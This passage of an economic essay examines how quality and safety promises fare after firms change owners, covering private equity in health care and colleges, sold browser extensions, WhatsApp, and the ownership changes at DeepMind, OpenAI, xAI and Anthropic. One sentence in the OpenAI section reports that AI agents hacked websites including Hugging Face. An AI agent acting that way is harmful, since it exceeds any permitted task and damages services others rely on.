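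Leading AI developers also don't meet several of the conditions that Hakenes and Peitz's result requires. A developer's care depends on budgets and staff that a new owner can change within months, unlike a doctor's skill, which stays with the doctor. Customers can judge a chatbot's writing after one use, but not whether its developer tested it properly for rare dangers. Developers' reputations are public, so what customers expect after a sale may depend on what they think everyone else expects.

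The purchase price of an AI developer is unlikely to keep careless buyers away. Price deters bad doctors from buying a medical practice because they would quickly lose the patients they paid for. But a company that buys an AI developer mainly for its technology and engineers will keep most of what it paid for even if the developer's reputation for safety collapses.

Reputation may transfer more reliably when it transfers gradually. Hakenes and Peitz mention that gradual transfer is more common in consulting and investment banking, where firms have many senior people and don't depend on a single owner. An AI developer is more like these firms than like a doctor's practice. If the staff responsible for safety stay after a sale and keep their authority, customers have some reason to rely on the old record. But if those staff leave one at a time over several years, customers may never see a single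 event that prompts them to reconsider.

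## What have buyers done with trusted companies and products?

Models of trade in names differ on whether quality falls after a sale, because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly customers notice a change and how they respond. The best evidence comes from industries where companies often change hands and someone other than the owner records what happens to customers. Much of it concerns American health care, because Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, keeps records of the treatments it pays for.

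Many of the buyers in this research are private equity firms, which use money from investors and lenders to buy companies, change how they operate and then sell them. They usually plan to hold each investment for about three to seven years, according to *Lifecycle regulation of private equity in healthcare*. Like venture capital funds, they have a reason to protect whatever the next buyer can check.

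Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose infections rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients at hospitals that got a new owner, and from 10 to 11 at similar hospitals that didn't. The researchers would attribute 2 of the 3 extra infections per 1,000 patients to the purchase. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales, so researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar trends before the sales.

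### Nursing homes and hospitals

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

A simple before-and-after comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2 per cent. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which would have hidden some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used patients' distance from the homes. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, so those living near one owned by private equity are more likely to go there, and where they live has little to do with their health. Estimated this way, going to such a home raised the chance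 of death by 11 per cent. Since roughly 15 per cent of patients died within the period, that is between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients.

Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient after a purchase. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the tasks that require the most medical training, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths occurred mainly among patients at relatively low risk. Gupta and colleagues think these patients may have suffered because assistants had less time to help them move around and to keep rooms clean enough to prevent infections.

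Other research on nursing homes is less negative. Gupta and colleagues cite Huang and Bowblis's study of five chains in Ohio, which found little evidence of lower quality but didn't examine deaths. They also cite two studies in which homes owned by private equity did as well as or better than others during the COVID-19 pandemic. Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Care or Profit?*, searched five databases for research on private equity in American nursing homes and found only 12 studies that met their criteria.

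Hospitals show a similar pattern. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals, using data on nearly five million Medicare admissions. It counted largely preventable harms during hospital stays, such as falls and certain infections. In the three years after a purchase, these harms increased by 25.4 per cent relative to the other hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in large veins, rose by 37.7 per cent even though the hospitals inserted 16 per cent fewer lines.

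Harms rose from about 18 to 23 per 10,000 admissions. A hospital with 5,000 such admissions a year would go from about nine cases to eleven, which even a well-informed patient could easily attribute to bad luck. Researchers detected the change only by combining data from dozens of hospitals. The increase happened even though Medicare pays hospitals less if they perform badly on these measures.

A later study by some of the same researchers compared emergency departments at 49 bought hospitals with those at 293 others. It found seven additional deaths per 10,000 visits at the bought hospitals, an increase of 13 per cent, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. The bought hospitals cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18 per cent and employed 11.6 per cent fewer full-time staff overall. They made similar salary cuts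 in intensive care, but deaths there did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*.

Buyers might have chosen hospitals that were already getting worse, in which case quality would have declined under the old owners too. Miller reports that private equity firms tend to buy hospitals in better financial health, because these can take on more debt. Such a hospital could still have had declining standards of care, but it is less likely to have needed to cut staff to survive.

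### Dialysis clinics and colleges

Kidney patients usually visit a dialysis clinic several times a week, so they have many chances to notice a decline. In *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by large chains, using the records of nearly a million patients. After the purchases, patients at these clinics were 4.2 per cent more likely to go into hospital in a given month. Survival among new patients fell by 1.3 to 2.9 per cent, depending on how long the researchers followed them. New patients were also 8.5 per cent less likely to receive a transplant or join the waiting list in their first year.

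The acquired clinics replaced skilled nurses with less-skilled technicians and gave each employee 11.7 per cent more patients. They also raised doses of an anaemia drug, for which Medicare paid by the unit, by 129 per cent. Quality improved slightly on one measure, how often dialysis removed enough waste from the blood. Some of these results come from following the same patients before and after a purchase, so a change in the kind of patient can't easily explain them.

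The chains mostly applied methods they already used elsewhere, so lower quality after a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer set out to exploit the old owner's good name. The independent clinics could have raised their drug doses too, but they paid more for the drug and would have earned only 55 per cent of the chains' profits. A buyer can therefore have more reason to adopt a practice than the previous owner had, even with the same patients and reputation.

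*When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge* (Eaton, Howell and Yannelis, 2018) offers stronger evidence that new owners profited from earlier trust. It covers 88 private equity deals involving 994 for-profit American colleges, including some that the new owners founded. After a purchase, profits tripled, enrolment rose by almost half and annual tuition rose by $1,600. Graduation rates fell by 13 per cent and graduates' earnings by 5.8 per cent.

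Eaton and colleagues tested whether outcomes had worsened simply because the colleges recruited weaker students after a purchase. They looked at students on two-year courses who had enrolled before the purchase and then spent at least a year under the new owner. The drop in these students' graduation rates was more than half as large as the drop among students who enrolled later, and their loan repayment rates fell as much as the later students' did.

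Eaton and colleagues describe this as the breach of an implicit contract, an idea that Shleifer and Summers applied to hostile takeovers in 1988. To establish a college, its founders may have had to show students and the government that it offered a useful education, although no written contract set a standard. A buyer with no relationship to these groups can break the bargain. Legal actions against the colleges also increased sharply after purchases, mostly over recruiting violations and misleading claims about loans, graduation rates or jobs. The researchers couldn't observe intentions, but colleges that misstate their results are relying on students to believe them.

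### Purchases that improved quality

Private equity had the opposite effect on restaurants. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) used Florida's health inspections from 2002 to 2012, when private equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Inspectors arrive unannounced and separate critical violations, such as storing food at the wrong temperature, from less serious ones. After a purchase, critical violations fell by about 15 per cent compared with other restaurants in Florida, while less serious violations didn't change.

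A chain's parent company owns some of its restaurants, and franchisees, who pay to use the name and menu, own the others. Customers can hardly tell them apart, but the buyer of a chain has much less control over the franchisees. In chains that had both, critical violations fell by about 0.5 per inspection in company-owned restaurants and by only 0.2 in franchised ones, too little to distinguish from no change. This suggests that the buyers caused the improvement, because both kinds of restaurant should have improved equally if buyers had merely picked chains that were about to improve. The restaurants also employed slightly fewer people and charged less, so cutting costs doesn't always make a product less safe.

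Fertility clinics also improved after chains bought them. La Forgia and Bodner (2024), in *Getting Down to Business*, found that the share of embryo transfers that led to a live birth rose by 13.6 per cent, and the number of treatment cycles rose by 27.2 per cent. Clinics can raise their success rate by transferring several embryos at once, but this leads to more twins and triplets, which is riskier for mothers and babies. The clinics that chains bought had fewer multiple births. La Forgia and Bodner found no sign that the clinics had achieved these results by choosing younger or healthier patients. Clinics that signed a management contract with a chain but were not sold to it did not improve.

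*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) compared 125 German hospitals that changed owners with 821 that didn't. After adjusting for how ill patients were, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual rate. Deaths from strokes didn't change significantly. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to have a laboratory for treating blocked heart arteries. The purchases may have caused less of that increase than the averages suggest, because there was some sign that the two groups were already diverging beforehand.

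Private equity purchases of American hospitals may have helped heart attack patients. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* reports that these patients' 30-day death rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, with no significant change for four other conditions. Kannan and colleagues caution that such a result could come from hospitals treating lower-risk patients.

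Several other studies found little effect either way:

- Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, followed about 24,000 patients whose family doctors' practices private equity firms had bought. Hospital admissions didn't change significantly in the next 18 months, and emergency visits fell by 1.4 per cent.
- *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020) examined ordinary hospital mergers in the United States. Patients reported slightly worse experiences, but death rates stayed the same.
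- Sheen (2014), in *The Real Product Market Impact of Mergers*, looked at competing manufacturers that merged. Over two to three years their products became more alike in quality and their prices fell relative to other brands. Convergence can improve the worse product, but it can also make the better one worse.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the cases with the clearest changes.

| Business | Who mostly pays | How customers can respond to quality | Change after purchase |
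|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes | Government | Ratings exist, but families rarely act on them | Deaths up 11% |
| US hospitals bought by private equity | Medicare, for the patients studied | Preventable harms are too rare for a patient to notice a trend | Preventable harms up 25% |
| US dialysis clinics | Medicare | Patients rarely switch | Monthly risk of a hospital stay up 4.2% |
| US for-profit colleges | Government grants and loans | Results appear years after enrolment | Graduation rate down 13% |
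| Florida restaurants | Customers | Diners can easily go elsewhere | Critical violations down 15% |
| US fertility clinics | Patients | Clinics must publish success rates | Live births per transfer up 13.6% |
| German hospitals | Insurers, at fixed prices | Heart attack patients have little time to choose | Heart attack deaths down 10% |

Customers' ability to judge quality matters a lot, but only where they act on what they learn. Nursing homes have public ratings of up to five stars. Ratings fell after private equity firms bought homes, but earlier research found that demand responds weakly or not at all to ratings. In the basic example, where a reputation is worth 100, suppose ratings reveal nine in ten lapses but only one in 20 families then chooses another home. Reputation can then deter only lapses that save about 4 or less. For a restaurant where diners discover only half of lapses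 but half of the diners then leave, the limit is about 22.

Diners can't see most of a kitchen, but Bernstein and Sheen found that chains with more critical violations had worse customer reviews. Restaurants were also more likely to close in the year after a bad set of inspections. The fertility clinics had an even clearer incentive, because a 1992 law requires them to publish their success rates. A patient might use a clinic only a few times, but those rates let later patients learn from earlier patients' results.

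Repeat customers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reputation to keep a company careful. Dialysis patients return constantly, but they seldom switch clinics because travelling to another one is so difficult. Bernstein and Sheen mention a similar problem at motorway exits, where many diners will never return. A franchisee there can serve worse food while the chain's other restaurants bear most of the damage to the shared name. This may be why some chains prefer to run those sites themselves.

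Who pays also matters. In the nursing home study, quality fell mainly at homes that received an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. The for-profit colleges got about 90 per cent of their revenue from public sources, and they received much of it whether or not students graduated. When the government raised the limit on student loans in 2007, colleges owned by private equity increased tuition faster than other for-profit colleges. Fertility patients mostly pay for their own treatment, so a clinic loses revenue when they stop trusting it.

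But German insurers also pay for patients' care, and heart attack care improved there. Bayindir and colleagues argue that many German hospitals were short of money and couldn't raise prices, so a new owner helped by paying for equipment. This is consistent with the view that a buyer changes both what a company can afford to do and what it has reason to do. If the previous owner wanted to provide good care but lacked the money, a sale can improve quality even where customers have no influence.

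Debt can have the opposite effect. Buyers often make the company they bought repay the loan used to buy it. Interest payments at the nursing homes rose by more than 200 per cent, and quality fell mainly at homes with more debt. A company that has to make a large payment this year may value money now far more than money later, as if it had a lower discount factor. Private equity firms usually borrow to buy restaurants as well, so debt alone doesn't determine the result. Matsa (2011) found that supermarkets with high debt ran out of products more often. Bernstein and Sheen, who discuss that finding, suggest that later buyouts may differ because buyers have changed how much they borrow.

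The evidence on competition is mixed. Fertility clinics improved more where they had more competitors. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity increased nursing staff in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. But dialysis clinics got worse by about the same amount whether or not a purchase reduced local competition, and German hospitals improved even where they had few rivals. Competitors can discipline a new owner only if customers are able and willing to switch to them.

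### Software that users have already agreed to trust

Someone who installs a browser extension, a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, decides once whether to trust it, whereas a diner decides whether to trust a restaurant before every meal. Updates to the extension usually arrive automatically after that, so if the developer sells it, the new owner can send updates to everyone who trusted the old one.

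In 2013 the blogger Amit Agarwal sold a Chrome extension with more than 30,000 users for a four-figure sum. The new owner soon released an update that inserted ads into the pages users visited, and Google later removed the extension from its store. In 2020 the developer of the extensions Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, which had more than 300,000 users between them, sold both to buyers whose update collected users' data. The same year, the developer of The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, sold it to an unidentified buyer. Google removed it in February 2021 because it contained malware.

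Such sales are tempting because an honest owner who charges nothing and shows no advertisements earns nothing from users' trust. A buyer who planned to run the extension the same way would therefore pay almost nothing for it. Suppose another buyer can make 10 a month by misusing the extension, with a one in five chance each month that someone discovers the misuse and has the extension removed. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the extension is worth about 48 to that buyer, who can easily outbid an honest one.

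Polyfill.io shows how far this can spread when the people affected don't know the product exists. It was a free service that helped older browsers display modern websites. Website owners added a link to it, and their visitors' browsers fetched its code automatically. In February 2024 a company called Funnull took over the service's web address. Andrew Betts, who had created the original project but never owned the address, immediately urged website owners to remove the link.

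In June 2024 the security company Sansec reported that more than 100,000 websites used the service and that it was sending some of their visitors to other sites, including betting sites. The domain registrar suspended the address within days, and Google warned affected advertisers. The service's operators said they had been defamed. In 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull and accused it of altering the code to redirect people to scam and gambling sites.

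Many website owners had ignored the change of ownership, and some were slow to react even to the misuse. About a week after Sansec's report, the internet-scanning company Censys still found links to the service on more than 380,000 servers. The links were harmless by then because the address had stopped working, but they suggest that many owners had forgotten they relied on the service. Visitors to these websites had never chosen the service and had no practical way to avoid it.

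These cases became famous because they went wrong. Nobody reports on an extension that keeps working after it is sold, so we can't use them to estimate what share of buyers misuse software. They do show that an unknown buyer can acquire the trust of hundreds of thousands of people in one transaction and profit from it before most of them find out.

### What happened to WhatsApp's privacy assurances

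WhatsApp's users knew that Facebook had bought it. Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service in February 2014 for about $19 billion, when WhatsApp had about 450 million users. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had publicly opposed advertising and the collection of personal data. They assured users that the service would remain independent and nothing would change for them. That April, the US Federal Trade Commission told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its existing privacy promises.

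In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms to let it share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could use them to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the use of their data for advertising. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook had said that it couldn't reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. The Commission found that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for providing incorrect or misleading information.

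Facebook said the errors were unintentional. Acton later told *Forbes* that Facebook had coached him to tell regulators that combining the data would be very difficult. The fine was for misleading a regulator, not for breaking a promise to users, and it amounted to less than two days of Facebook's revenue at the time. The purchase remained approved. Someone considering a similar promise might reasonably have concluded that they could afford to break it.

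Users didn't leave in large numbers. WhatsApp had passed one billion users in early 2016 and reached two billion by 2020. A messaging service is useful only if one's friends use it too, so someone who objected to the new terms couldn't easily switch alone. Facebook also improved the protection of what people wrote, even though it weakened the protection of information about who they were. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for all its users, which prevents even WhatsApp from reading their messages.

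In January 2021, WhatsApp told users that they would have to accept a new privacy policy to keep using the service. Many misunderstood how much data it would share, and millions joined the rival services Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the change by three months to explain it. The policy had little practical effect on private messages, but the notice requiring users to accept it caused more visible protest than the sharing of phone numbers had in 2016.

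The founders lost influence over the promise they had made. Acton left in 2017, giving up about $850 million in unvested shares, and Koum left the following year. Acton told *Forbes*, "I sold my users' privacy." Giving up the shares suggests that he cared about more than money, but it didn't restore the original terms.

### Which of these features AI developers share

Like diners and fertility patients, businesses that use an AI model pay for it themselves and quickly notice if it gets worse, which favours a new owner who maintains quality. But customers can't see how well a developer tests for rare dangers. In that respect the developer is more like a hospital with two extra infections a year, except that there may be no failures at all before one that does very great damage.

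The software cases are relevant because AI developers run most of their models on their own computers and can change them without asking customers to install anything. Business customers can often keep a particular version for a time and test the next one before switching. But keeping the same version doesn't stop a new owner from storing more of a customer's data, spending less on security or watching less closely for misuse. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is better protected, because a sale can't change its copy.

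AI products also reach people who never chose them. If a bank uses a model to answer questions, its customers may not know which company developed the model or who owns that company. They are in much the same position as visitors to a website that relied on polyfill.io. If the developer is sold, the bank can switch suppliers for them, but only if it notices the sale and thinks it is worth investigating.

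The hospital studies suggest looking at staffing after a change of owner. Researchers could see large cuts in staff and salaries because American hospitals report their costs to Medicare. A new owner of an AI developer could make similar cuts to safety teams, but outsiders have no comparable records for AI developers. They would have to rely on publicly known departures and what the company chooses to disclose.

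Large technology companies are also more likely than debt-funded investors to buy a leading AI developer, as Google did when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Such a buyer may have less need to cut costs quickly, but it already has its own practices. Dialysis clinics adopted the practices of the chains that bought them, and fertility clinics improved more when the chain that bought them had better results. To judge whether a developer will stay careful after a sale, customers may therefore learn more from how the buyer has tested and released its own models than from the developer's old record.

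## What happened to safety undertakings when AI developers changed owner or legal form?

Four leading AI developers have changed owner or legal form since 2014. Google bought DeepMind that year. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, took on profit-seeking investors in 2019 and reorganised again in 2025. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Anthropic listed its shares in November. All four developers had made promises about safety or who would control the technology, and some lasted much longer than others.

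### DeepMind under Google

According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Facebook offered more money for the company than Google did, and Elon Musk also tried to buy it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. DeepMind's founders gave up money to get the owner they wanted, unlike the seller in the earlier example of a careful and a careless bidder, who took the highest price.

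When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of the sale also ruled out military and intelligence uses.

DeepMind refused to reveal who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it did anything. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google. In 2021, seven years after the sale, the technology news site Fudzilla reported that Hassabis had told staff the talks were over. The job of reviewing DeepMind's work, which the founders had wanted an ethics board to do, would go to a board made up mainly of senior Google executives. One of its members was Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google.

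DeepMind made another promise after the sale, when it started working with British hospitals. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. When journalists revealed the scale of the data sharing in 2016, DeepMind said it would never link the data to Google's accounts, products or services, and it appointed a panel of independent reviewers. In 2018 Google announced that it would take over the app's team, and the panel ended.

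The hospitals still controlled the data under their contracts, so Google could argue that it had kept to the wording of the promise. But an internal reorganisation ended DeepMind's separation from Google, which had made some patients feel safer. Google suffered few consequences. Britain's data protection regulator had found in 2017 that the Royal Free broke the law by sharing the records, but it fined nobody. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected, and the courts rejected the claim.

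The undertaking on military use lasted longest. In 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted both passages in February 2025 and announced a contract for classified military work in April 2026. On May 1 the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI use on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

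In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a failed attempt to stop the contract from inside the company while senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in. Turner says the contract has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that its limits are weaker than those OpenAI obtained. Turner also says Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

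A Google director also resigned over the military contracts in June (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October. Liguori had joined in 2023, nine years after the sale, to work on problems such as routing electricity more efficiently, and had thought of DeepMind as "a dream company". DeepMind's old reputation was still attracting staff two years after Google had ended the talks on autonomy.

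These resignations are the main visible harm to Google. Staff protests persuaded Google not to renew the drone contract in 2018, but in 2026 it went ahead with its agreement. Customers who objected also had fewer alternatives, because seven other companies had made similar agreements.

DeepMind has since become less distinct from its owner. Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive during a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures. Later that month, Google was preparing to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026)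 reports that some people inside the company feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Moving the team does not mean cutting it, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had lost influence.

### OpenAI's two changes of legal form

OpenAI's first undertaking was its legal form. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the common good, with no shareholders to satisfy. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company under its control to raise money. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. For example, if a $10 million investment grew into a claim worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

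The cap mattered for safety because it limited what investors could gain from winning a race. It lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. An investor in the same position could now keep the whole $3 billion. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares. The company "remains technically under the control of a nonprofit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

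Outsiders noticed this change early enough to affect it. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge the plan in court. OpenAI abandoned that part of its restructuring in May 2025. This is the clearest case of outsiders preserving an undertaking while a developer changed its legal form, though they had the support of public officials with legal powers.

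Musk, a co-founder and early donor, went to court himself to seek Altman's removal and the reversal of the conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the case turned on timing, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. Donors will find it hard to enforce a promise in court when a company weakens it in stages, because they may have little harm to show after the first stage and may miss the deadline if they wait for the last.

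OpenAI's most precise safety undertaking failed between the company's two changes of legal form. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

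OpenAI had the same legal form when it made this promise and when it failed to keep it, but the balance of power inside the company had shifted. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. Sutskever had supported the dismissal, which may have reduced the team's influence. OpenAI would have needed computing power to train and run products under any board, and that competing need could also explain the refusals.

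Outsiders couldn't check the promise because they couldn't see how OpenAI divided its computing power. They learned of the failure ten months after the promise, from people who were leaving. Leike, a senior researcher, moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Investors seem not to have minded much, since OpenAI was worth $852 billion by June 2026.

### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, but said it might wait a while because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said there was a lot to do on safety and on cooperation between industry and governments, and that he was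 "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure on the grounds that the company has to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. If he meant this, it is a problem for the argument that reputation keeps developers careful. Shareholders who expected to lose more money from a safety lapse than from extra tests and delays would want those precautions themselves, and a stock market listing would not get in the way. Altman seems to expect that some shareholders would object to them.

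But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. SpaceX's shares had risen after its June listing and then fallen quickly. The *New York Times* reported that month that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, with SpaceX's listing a top consideration. War with Iran had pushed up oil prices and unsettled the markets. AI agents had hacked websites including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. A company might put off a sale at such a time to avoid a low price or awkward questions, but say the reason was safety because that sounds better.

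The June statement is useful because OpenAI made it before the alarm in September. But it didn't mention safety, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that managers expected a listing to limit their freedom in some way.

The delay would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had known it would be expensive, but markets were unsettled in September and OpenAI probably expected waiting to cost little. Two months later, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78 (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have missed a good opportunity, but Altman couldn't have known that when he decided to wait.

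Even as a private company, OpenAI depends on investors. It spends more than it earns, so it has to keep raising money from people who expect a return. They can't sell their shares as easily as the owners of a listed company can, and no daily share price shows what they think of a delayed model. A listing would let shareholders show their disapproval faster and more publicly.

### xAI inside SpaceX

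xAI had made fewer promises. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025, more than a year later.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for measuring and limiting severe risks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that xAI missed that deadline. In July xAI released its strongest model, Grok 4, without the usual report on safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. It published the revised framework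 in August.

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, after these lapses, so the takeover can't have caused them. Musk controlled both companies, so he kept the final say over how careful xAI would be.

The merger of xAI and SpaceX spread the financial loss from any safety lapse at xAI across the owners of the combined company. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI made up a fifth of the total. A scandal that destroyed half of xAI's value would have cost its owners half their investment before the merger, but would have reduced the combined company's value by only 10 per cent. Many of SpaceX's customers buy rocket launches or satellite internet, and an unsafe chatbot gives them little reason to leave.

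SpaceX's June listing then brought in outside shareholders. Xinhua gives the sum raised as $75 billion, a record at the time, while Ma's later article puts it at $85 billion. Anyone who wanted a share of the rocket business had to buy into xAI as well, even if they disliked its safety record. The fall in SpaceX's share price after the listing is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of xAI's conduct.

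### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic broke SpaceX's record on November 19, 2026, when investors paid $93.5 billion in its public offering. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Several of these companies sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they may profit from Anthropic's growth as suppliers as well as shareholders.

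Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and soon fell to around $100, which valued the company at more than $1 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. That is an average of nearly $44 million per employee. If the estimate includes the founders, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day.

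Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would train and release its systems only as fast as it could be confident that they were safe and that people could control them. He added that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances.

More cash could help a company wait. Anthropic received nearly $118 billion from the two sales together, about seven times its revenue in the third quarter. But it reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, three times its revenue. Net losses can include large non-cash accounting charges, so this figure doesn't show how long the money will last.

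Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that Anthropic can ignore its shareholders. He told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reason to pressure the company. He also warned that in a dispute over safety, founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trust that appoints most of the company's directors.

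Suppose Anthropic delays a model by two months for extra tests, and its shares fall by 4 per cent. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $800 million on paper within days, and an employee with $10 million would lose $400,000.

They would also lose money on these shares if there were an accident. An accident that halved the share price would cost the founder $10 billion. For someone who cared only about money, the two-month delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than eight percentage points. This threshold is the same for the founder and the employee, because the losses from a delay and from an accident both grow in proportion to the stake. Owning more shares therefore doesn't by itself favour either caution or haste. But most safety tests probably reduce the chance of such an accident by much less than eight percentage points, even when the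 harm to everyone else would justify the delay.

Staff who sell shares early avoid part of the penalty for a later scandal, but selling 10 per cent makes little difference as long as investors understand what they are buying. The money from a sale could also make some employees more willing to resign or speak out.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute (and not the economist behind the reputation models), was more worried about Anthropic's culture. She told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Her comment is a prediction, and neither she nor Tallarita had seen Anthropic make a decision as a listed company.

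Amodei's promise will be difficult to check because it has no date or test. If Anthropic released a model early, it could say that it had become confident sooner than expected. A promise he made in September is more specific. Ma reports that Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. If Anthropic narrows that access, the evaluators will know at once, but outsiders will learn of it only if the evaluators are free to say so.

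### Developers that revised their policies under the same owners

Anthropic weakened its best-known undertaking before it listed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures hadn't kept up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone while competitors pushed ahead. The new version also added regular public reports on risk.

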